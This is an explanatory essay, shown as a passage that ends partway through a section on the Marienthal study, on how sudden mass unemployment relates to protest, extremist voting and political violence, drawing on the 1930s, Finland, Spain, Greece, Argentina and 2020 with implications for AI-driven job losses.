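# Sudden mass unemployment and political violence: the historical record and what it implies for AI

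## What counts as a job-loss shock, and what can follow one

Mass unemployment is the loss of work by a large part of a country's or region's labour force. Economists, historians and political scientists have long studied its political effects, chiefly through the Great Depression of the 1930s, the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe and the financial crises of recent decades. That record is now also relevant to artificial intelligence, which could displace many workers within a few years.

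Mass unemployment can be followed by very different political outcomes. In Germany, mass unemployment after 1929 came with street fighting and a surge of votes for the Nazi party, and by the summer of 1933 a dictatorship had replaced the republic. In the United States, where job losses in the same years were of broadly similar size, voters elected a new president in 1932 and the constitution remained in force. An explanation of how job losses lead to political violence has to account for both outcomes.

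### Five properties of a shock

A job-loss shock is a rise in job losses that is large and fast compared with normal turnover in the country or region. Turnover is the baseline because people lose and leave jobs even in good years. The losses that matter most here come from displacement, in which the employer cuts, closes, moves or automates the work for reasons unrelated to the worker's conduct.

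If employers in a region of 100,000 workers cut 10,000 jobs, the size of the shock is a tenth of the workforce. Speed matters because retirements and ordinary job changes could absorb most of the cuts if they took ten years rather than six months. Duration is the time before the people affected work again, which may be short if a factory recalls its staff and very long if a mine has closed for good. Concentration is where the losses fall and on whom. Losses spread across the region change most neighbourhoods little, but the same number in two towns also deprives shops of customers and schools of tax revenue. If most of the 10,000 belong to one ethnic or religious group, the loss may look like something done to that group. The last property is the share of lost earnings that insurance, savings schemes or public jobs replace, since losing a fifth of household income is very different from losing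 all of it.

A shock can be severe in one of these ways and mild in another. The American factory towns that lost work to Chinese imports, for instance, lost it slowly, but the losses were very concentrated.

### What the unemployment rate misses

Most comparisons begin with the unemployment rate, which is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force (the employed plus the unemployed). The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the United States rate every month, based on a survey of households rather than a count of people collecting unemployment benefit. To count as unemployed, a person must have no job, be available for work and, with few exceptions, have looked for work in the past four weeks.

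Because that last condition excludes people who aren't searching for work, the unemployment rate can understate job losses after a shock. In a town with a labour force of 1,000, 50 unemployed people make a rate of 5 per cent. If a factory closes and all 100 people who lose their jobs look for work, the rate rises to 15 per cent. If 60 of them see no point in searching, they no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labour force, so the rate is 90 out of 940, or 9.6 per cent, although the town has lost the same number of jobs. Iowa State University's *Why aren't citizens who have given up looking for work not included* explains that statisticians call such people "marginally attached" if they want work, are available and have searched at some time in the past year.

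Unemployment counts also miss cuts in hours. The Illinois Department of Employment Security's *Glossary of Labor Force Terms Used in the Current Population Survey* defines people who work between 1 and 34 hours a week because business is slack as employed. If a factory halves all its workers' hours, the unemployment count therefore doesn't rise.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six measures, U-1 to U-6, which partly correct for this. U-3 is the official rate. U-1 counts only people who have been out of work for 15 weeks or longer. U-2 counts only job losers and people whose temporary jobs have ended, so it comes closest to measuring displacement. U-5 adds the marginally attached, which would bring the rate in the town above back to 15 per cent, and U-6 also adds people on short hours who want full-time work. None of the six counts employees who turn up every day but are not paid,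 which was common in Russia in the 1990s. Hidden unemployment is the general name for lost work that the official rate leaves out.

The wording of a survey question can change the measured unemployment rate. Until 1994, the American survey asked men whether they had done any work for pay, but asked women whether they had been "keeping house or something else". Many women who were looking for jobs answered that they were keeping house. According to Lumen Learning's *Measuring Unemployment*, the women's unemployment rate rose by half a percentage point when the survey asked both the same question, adding more than a quarter of a million people to the count. Small differences in unemployment between countries or decades may also come from how the question was asked.

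### Seven outcomes, and why they do not form a ladder

What can follow a shock ranges from nothing visible to the end of a political system.

| Outcome | What happens | What it takes besides discontent |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | People stop voting, leave organisations, move away or suffer in private | Nothing further |
| Protest | Demonstrations and strikes, mostly peaceful | A common demand and someone to call people together |
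| Riot | Crowds damage property or hurt people, usually for hours or days | A crowd and a trigger, but little lasting organisation |
| Anti-system vote | Voters back a party that seeks to replace the system of government | Elections, and such a party on the ballot |
| Organised violence | Militias, insurgents or state forces use violence over months or years | Recruits, weapons, money and command |
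| Fall of a government | Leaders lose office under the existing rules | Loss of support in parliament, the ruling party or the army |
| Regime change | New rules of government replace the old ones | A group able to take over, and a state that cannot or will not stop it |

The outcomes in the table do not form a scale of rising anger with regime change at the top, because events in real cases do not follow that order. A government can fall to a parliamentary vote without any rioting, or stay in power through years of riots. In Germany, a party that gained much of its strength through elections went on to abolish them. Some outcomes may be substitutes, since a person who can vote for a radical party has less need to riot.

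The American sociologist Charles Tilly raised the general objection in *Comparative Politics* in 1973. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had explained violence, instability and revolution together as results of social change that happened faster than political institutions could adapt. Tilly replied that Huntington had assumed these things were closely related, when that was a theory he needed to test. The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, whose *Why Men Rebel* (1970) was the period's best-known work on the subject, later partly came to agree. He had used "political violence" to cover riots, demonstrations, conspiracies and rebellions, but in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr (2011) acknowledged that only some of those events involved violence. A finding that unemployment raises "political violence" in his original sense could therefore mean more armed attacks or only more marches.

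### Opportunity cost

Three families of theory connect a lost job to these outcomes, and they disagree about which link is the weak one.

One explanation for why job loss might lead to violence comes from economics. Cramer, in *Unemployment and Participation in violence*, names Jack Hirshleifer among its pioneers. Fighting and protesting take time, and people who take part give up chiefly the wages they could have earned instead. When jobs vanish, they have less to give up, so more people should take part. Guardado, writing on the seasons of conflict, gives an example of the reverse, in which available work drew men away from fighting. Desertions from the Confederate army in the American Civil War rose sharply in June and July, when tobacco was ready to harvest and farms needed workers. Both armies in the Russian Civil War, made up largely of peasants, also had trouble with desertion in summer.

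In theory, only some economic losses lead to conflict. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which people divide their labour between producing goods and seizing them from others. A boom in a labour-intensive industry, such as farming, raises wages and draws people away from seizing goods. A boom in a capital-intensive industry, such as oil, increases the wealth available to seize without raising wages, so conflict increases. These results depend on conflict being more labour-intensive than the rest of the economy. Lai (2025), in *Lecture 15 Conflict*, calls the two forces the opportunity-cost effect and the rapacity effect. The theory predicts that job losses are more dangerous where they cut the wages of people who could plausibly join a fight, and most dangerous where there is also wealth nearby to seize.

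On this reasoning, labour-market and education policies are alternatives to policing and deterrence as ways to change the incentives for violence, and *Public Policies for Peace* (Esposito and Wright, 2026) reviews them together. The reasoning also implies that a public job should calm a region more than a cheque of the same value, because the job takes up people's time. But Blattman and Annan, in *Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion*, report the serious objection that insurgent groups may already have all the recruits they want, in which case a larger pool of idle men changes little. They also point out that a fall in incomes can weaken the police or the army, so that violence rises after a slump for a reason unrelated to what people's time is worth.

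### Grievance

Grievance theories start from people's sense of having been wronged. Gurr's central concept, relative deprivation, is the gap people perceive between the goods and conditions of life they believe they are rightfully entitled to (their "value expectations") and those they think they can get and keep (their "value capabilities"). Poverty alone does not create this gap, so a man who never expected steady work may be poorer than a laid-off steelworker but feel less deprived.

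The word "rightfully" is especially important in Gurr's definition. In August 1765, crowds in the English county of Suffolk went from one workhouse to the next, pulling the buildings down. Until then, poor villagers had received small payments from their parishes while living at home, and they regarded the payments as a right. The authorities now proposed to lock them up to work. The crowds demanded the old arrangement, miserable as it was. Tilly uses the case in his later book to make a different argument, but it fits Gurr's definition well.

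James C. Davies, another American political scientist, applied the idea to change over time. In his J-curve, revolution is most likely when a long period of rising expectations and satisfaction ends in a short, sharp reversal. Expectations keep rising while real conditions worsen, and the gap soon becomes intolerable. On this view, the same number of layoffs should do more political damage after a boom than after a decade of stagnation.

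Knutsen (2014) tested that claim fairly directly in *Income Growth and Revolutions*, which examined 150 countries between 1919 and 2003. Low short-term growth raised the probability of both attempted and successful revolutions. Revolutions did come more often after J-curves, but mostly because every J-curve ends in an economic crisis. The long period of growth beforehand added little. Knutsen measured national income, not employment, so the result applies to job losses only to the extent that the two move together.

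Tilly objected in 1973 that if upheaval produced grievances and grievances produced conflict, faster change should bring more conflict, and he could not find that pattern. In France after 1830, periods of rapid urban growth tended to have less collective violence than other periods. Gurr himself, after studying some 1,000 events in 114 countries, had given little weight to the pace of industrialisation and urbanisation, and much more to factors such as discrimination, foreign support for dissidents and the legitimacy of the regime. But urban growth is a poor proxy for factory closures, so this evidence should not settle how much the speed of job loss matters.

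### Mobilisation

The third family takes discontent more or less for granted. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) were willing to assume that any society always contains enough discontent to supply a movement, provided the movement is well organised and backed by some established group. The money, labour and leadership available to movements vary. McCarthy and Zald use the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly, as their example. Older people did need help with medical costs, but they formed pressure groups only after the legislation was before Congress, when a lobby created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, organised them.

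Tilly (1978), in *From Mobilization to Revolution*, worked the idea out in more detail. Mobilisation is the process by which a passive collection of individuals becomes an active participant in public life. It is easier for a group with strong organisation, which Tilly defined as a shared identity multiplied by the density of ties between members. All Brazilians share an identity but most have no tie to one another; the members of a printers' union local have both. His measure of how mobilised a group is can be written as

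mobilisation = sum over all resources of (market value of the resource × probability that members deliver it when called on).

Tilly points out that the probability that members will comply depends on what the group asks them to do. As an invented example, suppose a union has 10,000 members, of whom 90% will vote as it advises, 30% will join a picket line and 1% will fight the police. It can then count on 9,000 voters, 3,000 pickets and 100 fighters. This is a second reason to keep the outcomes in the table separate.

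Mobilisation theory implies that job loss could make collective action less likely. Closing a factory gives workers grievances and free time, but it also removes a meeting place, a source of union dues and the daily contact between people with the same complaint. Studies of strikes disagree about whether concentrating similar workers in one place makes action more likely. Clark Kerr and Abraham Siegel compared strikes in eleven countries and argued that an "isolated mass" of similar workers, cut off from others, strikes most. Edward Shorter and Tilly sorted French districts by their industries and found the opposite, with the highest strike rates in big cities and the lowest in one-industry districts. The unemployed may differ from strikers, who still have labour to withhold, but living in a town full of people with the same misfortune does not necessarily lead them to organise.

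Gurr conceded in 2011 that most research supports Tilly's claim that organisation is the immediate source of political action, but he added that Tilly had failed to analyse how grievances and beliefs shape the way people organise. Both points seem fair. If there were always enough discontent for a revolution, it would be hard to see why low growth makes one more likely, as Knutsen found, unless slumps also strengthen the opposition or weaken the state. McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and based it mainly on left-wing American organisations.

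### Two traps in the evidence, and one way round them

Showing that job losses bring governments down requires comparing cases of political collapse, such as Germany in 1933, Indonesia in 1998 and Argentina in 2001, with countries that lost as many jobs and stayed calm. Finding severe job losses before each collapse is not enough. Methodologists call choosing cases because they have the outcome "selection on the dependent variable".

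Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast and all kept their workers under tight control, and many inferred that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression appeared to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the wider set of developing countries, the figure was only 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth, because many slow-growing countries had also repressed their workers. Geddes added that so simple a test could not disprove the theory.

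The opposite mistake is to treat a handful of peaceful cases as a refutation. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, accepted this criticism of case selection but noted that a cause may only raise the probability of an outcome. If a severe shock raises the yearly chance of a government's violent overthrow from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, it is a powerful cause, but 95 out of 100 shocked countries will still get through the year without an overthrow. Peaceful cases are still needed for the comparison. Scholars also disagree about which cases belong in it, a dispute that David Collier and James Mahoney examine in *Insights and Pitfalls*. For job losses, the natural comparison group is every country or region that suffered a shock of a given size, whatever happened next.

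The other trap is inferring how individuals voted from the averages of places. Suppose two districts have 100 voters each. In the first, 10 people are unemployed and a radical party gets 20 votes. In the second, 30 are unemployed and it gets 40. The party does better where unemployment is higher, but these totals don't show whether the unemployed voted for it. All of them could have, or none, because even the second district has 70 employed voters, enough to supply all 40 votes. Shopkeepers there, for example, might have been frightened by the queues outside the labour office. This is called the ecological inference problem, and it has particularly affected the study of the Nazi vote.

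*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a classic 1950 paper by the sociologist W. S. Robinson, used American census figures for 1930 to show that a correlation across places can be the reverse of the correlation across individuals. About 10 per cent of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3 per cent of the native-born, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a small positive correlation among individuals (0.118). Across states, the correlation was −0.526, largely because immigrants had settled where the native population was well schooled. Someone with only the state figures could wrongly conclude that immigrants were more likely to be literate than natives. Surveys of individuals avoid this problem, but few exist for the 1930s.

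Even with good data on individuals, it is hard to isolate the effect of job loss, because places that lose jobs often had other troubles first. A natural experiment deals with this by comparing people or places hit by a shock with similar ones spared for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas used one to study violence in Colombia. When the world price of coffee falls, earnings drop more in districts that grow coffee than in those that don't, and local politics has very little influence on that price. If violence then rises more in the coffee districts, the lost earnings are the most likely reason. This inference holds only if violence would otherwise have followed the same trend in both kinds of district, which researchers can check for the years before the price fell but have to assume for the years after.

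## Speed, size and duration compared across countries

Comparing coffee districts can show that lost earnings make violence more likely, but not whether a country is in more danger if it loses a tenth of its jobs in one year than if it loses them over ten, because world prices fall for all the districts at once. Studying the effects of speed, size and duration requires comparing whole countries, which is a cruder method.

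### Seven episodes

The table below compares seven well-known shocks. "Time near the peak" is how long unemployment stayed at or above four-fifths of its peak. The figures for Finland, Spain and Greece are yearly averages compiled by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and available in *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The German figures count people registered at labour offices. The American figures for the 1930s are estimates by the economist Stanley Lebergott, and those for 2020 come from the monthly household survey. Argentina's figures come from a government survey of urban households.

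| Episode | Start (%) | Peak (%) | Time to peak | Points per year | Time near the peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.5 (1929) | 29.9 (1932) | 3 years | 7.1 | 2 years | Street fighting, a surge in the Nazi vote, dictatorship in 1933 |
| United States | 3.2 (1929) | 24.9 (1933) | 4 years | 5.4 | 4 years | Scattered unrest, a new president by election |
| Finland | 3.2 (1990) | 16.6 (1994) | 4 years | 3.4 | 4 years | Little violence, a change of government by election |
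| Argentina | 12.4 (October 1998) | 21.5 (May 2002) | 3.6 years | 2.5 | About 1 year | Riots, resignation of the president, constitution intact |
| Spain | 8.2 (2007) | 26.1 (2013) | 6 years | 3.0 | 5 years | Large and mostly peaceful protests, new parties |
| Greece | 7.8 (2008) | 27.8 (2013) | 5 years | 4.0 | 5 years | Strikes, riots, votes for a violent far-right party |
| United States | 3.5 (February 2020) | 14.7 (April 2020) | 2 months | 11.2 in 2 months | 2 months | Mass protests over a police killing, some riots |

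Larger or faster rises in unemployment did not consistently lead to worse unrest. Argentina had the smallest and slowest rise of the seven, yet its president resigned amid riots. Finland's rise was larger and faster but led to almost no violence. The American rise after 1929 was as large as the German one, but the political outcomes differed. Unrest also sometimes came before unemployment peaked. Argentina's president left office in December 2001, five months before the highest reading.

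Seven episodes are enough to refute a claim that a shock of a given size always destroys a political system, or never does, but far too few to estimate a probability. Only Germany's ended in regime change. Even if the seven were a random sample of severe shocks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of regime change would run from less than 1 per cent to about 58 per cent. They are not a random sample, since the German and Argentine shocks are famous largely because of what followed them.

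### How far the definitions differ

The German peak of about 30 per cent is a share of wage and salary earners. Farmers, shopkeepers and their families made up much of the German labour force, and the economic historian Angus Maddison, who counted them, put unemployment in 1932 at about 17 per cent. Trade unions, whose members worked mainly in industry, reported that nearly 44 per cent of their members were unemployed. Lebergott's American figures use the whole civilian labour force, so the United States probably had the worse shock when both countries are measured the same way.

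The American series also has problems. Lebergott subtracted an estimate of employment from a rather smooth estimate of the labour force, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond judges that his employment figures probably exaggerate the swings of the business cycle. He also counted people in government emergency jobs as unemployed. The economist Michael Darby counted them as employed, which lowers the rate by 4 to 7 percentage points in the years after 1933. *How great was the Great Depression unemployment?*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, reports that on Darby's figures unemployment fell from 22.9 per cent in 1932 to 9.1 per cent in 1937. Unemployment then stayed near its peak for two years rather than four. Even the starting point is uncertain. A monthly series from the National Bureau of Economic Research, in FRED's *Unemployment Rate for United States*, gives an implausibly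 low rate of 0.04 per cent for August 1929.

Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, especially between the 1930s and later decades. Comparisons among Finland, Spain and Greece are much more reliable.

### Finland in the 1990s

In 1990 Finland had one of the lowest unemployment rates in Europe. A lending boom had just ended, and Finnish banks were heading for a crisis. In 1991 Finland's large trade with the Soviet Union collapsed. The central bank kept interest rates high to defend the currency, but had to devalue it in November 1991 and let it float the next year. Output fell by about a tenth between 1990 and 1993.

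Finland's unemployment rate doubled to 6.6 per cent in 1991, then reached 11.7 per cent in 1992 and 16.3 per cent in 1993. The monthly figures in CEIC's *Finland Unemployment Rate* range from a low of 2.1 per cent in July 1990 to a high of 19.9 per cent in May 1994. Students looking for summer jobs raise the May figure, so the yearly averages are a better guide, but even these rose by more than 13 points in three years.

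High unemployment also spread to every region of Finland except the Åland islands, where the rate never went above 5.3 per cent, according to the Statistical Yearbook of Finland's *Unemployment rate by region, 1989–2005* (2006). In Päijät-Häme, in the south, unemployment rose from 3.1 per cent in 1990 to 20.6 per cent in 1993. It peaked at 13.9 per cent in Uusimaa, the region around Helsinki, and reached 22 per cent in Lapland in 1994. In Kainuu, in the north-east, it was still rising in 1997, when it reached 23.5 per cent, although the national rate had fallen by four points by then.

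The jobs did not come back quickly either. National unemployment stayed above 10 per cent for eight years. The lowest rate since then, 6.4 per cent in 2008, was twice the 1990 rate, and unemployment averaged 9.7 per cent in 2025.

Finland had no wave of political riots, and no party hostile to democracy gained ground, although most of the theories in the previous section imply that it was at risk. The shock was large and fast, it followed a boom, as in Davies's J-curve, and it lasted. Skinheads did attack immigrants in Joensuu, the main town of North Karelia, where unemployment had passed 20 per cent, but the attacks stayed local. Voters punished the government at the election of March 1995 by removing Esko Aho's centre-right coalition. The Social Democrat Paavo Lipponen then formed a cabinet that ranged from the Left Alliance, heir to the Finnish communists, to the conservatives. The populist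 Finnish Rural Party, which might have been expected to benefit, fell from 4.8 per cent of the vote to 1.3 per cent.

Its successor, the True Finns, broke through much later, going from 4.1 per cent of the vote in 2007 to 19.1 per cent in 2011, while unemployment rose by only about one percentage point. So the far right did far better after the mild shock than after the severe one. Generous unemployment benefits may explain part of the calm in the 1990s. It may also have mattered that much of the damage came from the fall of a foreign state, which left Finns with few people at home to blame, though the banks were an obvious target. Evidence from one country isn't enough to separate these explanations.

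### Spain and Greece after 2008

Spain and Greece are useful to compare because they shared a currency and their unemployment peaked at almost the same rate in the same year. The yearly averages in the table don't show how unevenly unemployment rose. Spanish unemployment rose by nearly 10 percentage points in the first two years, slowed, and rose again after 2011, according to FRED's series for Spain. Greek unemployment started rising later and increased by almost 12 points between 2010 and 2012.

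Protest in Spain was large and mostly peaceful. From 15 May 2011 crowds occupied city squares for weeks, and Podemos, a new left-wing party, later adopted many of the protesters' ideas. The combined vote share of the two main parties, which had alternated in power for decades, fell from 83.8 per cent in 2008 to 73.4 per cent in 2011, according to *Going to Extremes*, a history of elections after financial crises (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch 2015). No far-right party won a significant number of seats in the national parliament until Vox did in 2019, when unemployment was about 14 per cent, roughly half its peak.

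Greece was more violent. In May 2010 three bank workers died when rioters set fire to their branch in Athens. The socialist party PASOK fell from 44 per cent of the vote in 2009 to 13 per cent in May 2012, while Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, rose from almost nothing to 7 per cent. Golden Dawn members attacked migrants and political opponents, and one of them murdered the rapper Pavlos Fyssas in 2013. In 2020 a court found that the party's leaders had run a criminal organisation.

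Greek unemployment rose by four points a year and Spanish unemployment by three, but familiarity with high unemployment may explain the difference between the countries as much as speed does. Spain's rate was about 20 per cent in 1987 and 22 per cent in 1994, so families and trade unions had lived through something similar within one generation. The highest Greek rate between 1999 and 2009 was 12 per cent. If grievance depends on expectations, as Gurr argued, the same 27 per cent could feel very different in the two countries. But Greece also went through deeper spending cuts, and it had a history of street violence unrelated to the slump. Some of its worst riots in decades broke out after a policeman shot a fifteen-year-old boy in December 2008, a year when unemployment was the lowest in FRED's Greek series up to that point.

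### Why speed matters

Suppose that employers displace D per cent of the labour force at an even pace over T years. Each year D/T points of the labour force lose their jobs. Meanwhile the displaced find work at a yearly rate f, so that if E points are out of work at some moment, people are leaving that pool at a pace of f × E points a year. Extra unemployment grows as long as the inflow D/T exceeds the outflow fE. Solving for the end of the T years gives

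E = (D / (fT)) × (1 − e^(−fT)).

A rate of f = 0.5 means that about 39 per cent of displaced people find work within a year, and f = 0.1 means that fewer than 10 per cent do. With D = 20, extra unemployment at the end of the displacement is:

| | Losses over 2 years | Losses over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5 | 12.6 points | 4.0 points |
| f = 0.1 | 18.1 points | 12.6 points |

Spreading the losses over ten years cuts the peak by about two-thirds when jobs are easy to find, but by less than a third when they are scarce. The value 12.6 appears twice because the result depends on f and T only through their product. If people find work five times more slowly, the same losses therefore have to be spread over five times as long to keep the peak the same.

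Under the formula, the average displaced person spends 1/f years out of work, whatever the value of T. Total unemployment, added up over all the years, is therefore D/f, which is 40 point-years in the top row and 200 in the bottom row (one point-year is 1 per cent of the labour force out of work for one year). Slowing the losses lowers the peak but leaves this total unchanged. Speed matters a great deal if political trouble depends on how many people are out of work at once, but the job-finding rate matters more if trouble depends on the total time people spend out of work.

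In practice, f is unlikely to stay constant. When many people with the same skills search at once, they compete for the same vacancies, and shops and suppliers that have lost their customers stop hiring. If a two-year shock lowers f from 0.5 to 0.3, the peak rises from 12.6 to 15.0 points and the total from 40 to about 67 point-years. Faster losses would then also make unemployment last longer, which is probably the best reason to think they do more harm than slow ones.

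The United States in 2020 is at the other extreme. Unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent in February, a 50-year low, to 14.7 per cent in April, then fell to 13.3 per cent in May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Update on the misclassification that affected the unemployment rate*. Axios' *Unemployment rate soars to 14.7% in April* (2020) reported that the one-month rise of 10.3 points was unprecedented. The true rise was larger, because the survey classed many people who were absent from work as employed. Counting them as unemployed would have raised the April rate by almost five points. But most of the losses were temporary. The official April release, reproduced in In Business Phoenix's *Unemployment Rate at 14.7%, U.S. Lost a Record 20.5 Million Jobs*, listed 18.1 million people on temporary layoff and only 2.0 million who had lost their jobs permanently. Fewer than one in twenty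 of the unemployed had been out of work for 27 weeks or more. In the formula, f was very high because most people were waiting to be recalled and did not need to find a new employer. Federal payments also replaced much of the lost pay.

The mass protests of that summer began after a policeman killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. Layoffs may have left more people free to join them, as the opportunity-cost theory predicts. But the trigger had nothing to do with jobs, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

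### Elections between the wars

Larger datasets can help show whether voters respond to a sudden shock or to accumulated hardship. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke used data from 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939 to examine whether the German pattern held elsewhere. They looked at the vote for anti-system parties, chiefly fascists and their allies on the right and Communists on the left.

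They first compared each country's last election before the Depression with the election after 1929 at which extreme-right parties did best. Using the best result somewhat exaggerates the gains. The extreme right's average share of the vote rose from 1.2 to 7.4 per cent, or from 1.1 to 5.8 per cent without Germany. The median share after 1929 was only 1.8 per cent, and in nine of the 23 countries with figures, including the United States, no extreme-right party won any measurable vote.

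A country's history made a large difference to how vote shares changed after 1929. The next table gives the average changes in percentage points, calculated from de Bromhead and colleagues' estimates. The Communist columns omit Finland, which suppressed its Communist party in 1930.

| Countries | Extreme right | Extreme right, without Germany | Communists | Communists, without Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
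| Lost the First World War | +20.3 | +8.1 | +2.2 | −1.0 |
| Won it or stayed neutral | +2.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Not democratic before 1914 | +10.6 | +5.9 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Democratic before 1914 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

Germany accounts for more than half of the rise among the defeated countries, but the gap between the groups remains when Germany is excluded. The evidence did not support two other popular explanations. Countries with a powerful landowning elite before 1914 had larger fascist gains only when Germany was in the sample, and religious or linguistic divisions did not consistently raise the fascist vote.

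De Bromhead and colleagues then related the extreme-right vote to economic growth, comparing each country with itself over time and allowing for the many elections in which the vote was zero. Growth over the past one or two years had no reliable effect once they controlled for the period, the share of people living in towns and the electoral rules, but growth over three, four or five years did. They had written in an earlier working paper, *Right-Wing Political Extremism in the Great Depression* (2012), that "a year or two of contraction were not enough". This fits the idea that accumulated hardship matters more than its peak, and gives some reason to expect a smaller political effect from a brief shock like that of 2020.

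Growth had almost no effect on the extremist vote in countries that had been democracies before 1914. Finland was not one of them, and in 1929 anti-system parties of left and right took 28 per cent of its vote. By the 1990s it had been a democracy for more than seventy years, which may partly explain why a severe slump then won extremists so little support.

Electoral rules mattered too. A high threshold for entering parliament (the minimum share of the vote a party needs) clearly reduced the number of seats extremists won. It also seemed to reduce their votes, perhaps because people don't like to waste a ballot, but that result weakened once the estimates allowed for differences between periods. Having seats in parliament before the crisis also helped fascists. Their vote rose by 7.5 points on average where they already held seats in 1929, and by 1.3 points where they held none.

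The growth effect is modest. Germany's three-year growth fell from 18 per cent in 1928 to minus 16 per cent in 1932. In the basic model, a fall of that size adds 4.7 points to the extreme-right vote, but the actual increase was about 40 points. Allowing for Germany's short democratic history raises the figure to 7.8 points, which still leaves most of the Nazi surge unexplained.

Communist parties gained little from the slump, even though their own theory described it as the crisis of capitalism. There were exceptions, such as Bulgaria, where their vote rose from 2.5 to 13 per cent, but across countries the depth of the slump had no detectable effect on the Communist vote. De Bromhead and colleagues attribute this to the parties' strategy. In 1928 the Communist International in Moscow had told its member parties to treat social democrats as the main enemy, which ruled out alliances, while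 fascists promised active measures against the slump. If this explanation is right, which parties gained from economic distress depended in large part on what they offered voters.

Political turmoil can also deepen a slump, for example by frightening investors. De Bromhead and colleagues tested for this by using growth from a year earlier, and the result held. Their comparison of votes before and after 1929 has to leave out Italy, Poland and Yugoslavia, which held no democratic elections after that year. The working paper cites a count of 24 democratic regimes in Europe in 1920 and 11 in 1939. Many of them fell through coups or decrees, which a study of vote shares can't explain.

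### Elections after financial crises

Funke and colleagues covered a longer period, using 827 elections in 20 rich countries from 1870 to 2014 and a list of 103 banking crises. Their figures on extremist parties begin in 1919. In the five years after a crisis, the far right's average vote share rose from about 6 to about 10 per cent. As in the interwar study, the far left made no comparable gain. Since the Second World War, governing parties have lost about four percentage points after a crisis, and parliaments have gained about one party.

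General strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations also increased, from a combined total of about 1.2 a year before a crisis to just under 3 a year afterwards. Both demonstrations and riots became more frequent between the wars, but after 1950 only demonstrations did, with no detectable increase in riots.

These effects faded. The gain in far-right votes peaked about five years after the recession began and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the eighth year. That is reassuring, although a party that comes to power in year four can still do lasting damage.

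Funke and colleagues also find that the far-right vote rises more after banking crises than after other slumps, even deeper ones. Five years after a recession with a banking crisis, it was up by roughly a third, compared with 8 per cent after an ordinary recession. After slumps that were deeper than the average banking-crisis recession but involved no banking crisis, the rise was about 12 per cent. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a short summary of their work, suggests that voters excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock but blame a banking crash on bad policy and favouritism, and that bailouts add to their resentment. If this is right, blame matters more than the size of the loss.

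The evidence for it is thinner than the summary implies. Deep slumps without a banking crisis are rare, so the estimates for them are imprecise, and by the fifth year the difference from banking crises is not statistically significant. In the data since 1950 the two figures are close, at about 29 and 36 per cent. Between the wars the far right gained after every kind of recession, but the contrast with ordinary recessions is much firmer for the years since 1950. Finland is an awkward case here too, because it had a severe banking crisis in the early 1990s, yet Funke and colleagues' Nordic examples of far-right gains in those years come from Norway, Sweden and Denmark, where unemployment rose far less.

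De Bromhead and colleagues used national output, and Funke and colleagues used the dates of banking crises and recessions, so neither study measures job loss. Their results, like those of Knutsen's study of revolutions, probably apply only partly to job losses. Job losses that occurred while output kept growing would not count as a shock in either dataset.

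## What losing a job does to a person's politics

Most studies of individuals suggest that people typically respond to losing a job by withdrawing from politics. These studies can show how people who lost their jobs behaved, which election results and national output don't.

### An Austrian village after its factory closed

In the early 1930s Austrian socialists disagreed about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. Otto Bauer, who led the Social Democratic Party, suggested that a group of young researchers in Vienna settle the question by studying Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people south-east of the city. Nearly everyone there had depended on one textile factory, which closed in 1929. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins.

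The fieldwork lasted from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, explained that the ten psychologists on the team could not come just as reporters, so they made themselves useful. They distributed clothes, ran sewing and gymnastics classes, and placed students of different political convictions in the village's political groups. They also wrote down conversations, collected records from clubs and shops, and asked families to log their meals. If they suspected that a mother had recorded worse meals than her family ate, they had the doctor scold her for mistreating her children, then compared her indignant reply with her log.

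Before the closure, Marienthal was a Social Democratic stronghold with busy clubs and a workers' library. The next table lists some of the changes that *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) reported.

| Activity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929–1931 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper | 1927–1930 | −60% |
| Membership of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–1931 | −33% |
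| Membership of the German nationalist athletic club | 1927–1931 | −52% |
| Membership of the workers' cycling club | 1927–1931 | None |
| Membership of the Social Democratic cremation society | 1927–1931 | +19% |

Cost doesn't explain the declines, because the library had abolished its borrowing charge, the newspaper had a cheap rate for the unemployed, and the clubs had cut their fees to almost nothing. The organisations that kept their members offered them a financial benefit, such as bicycle insurance or help with funeral costs. The declines are also hard to reconcile with the opportunity-cost theory, since people had far more time than before.

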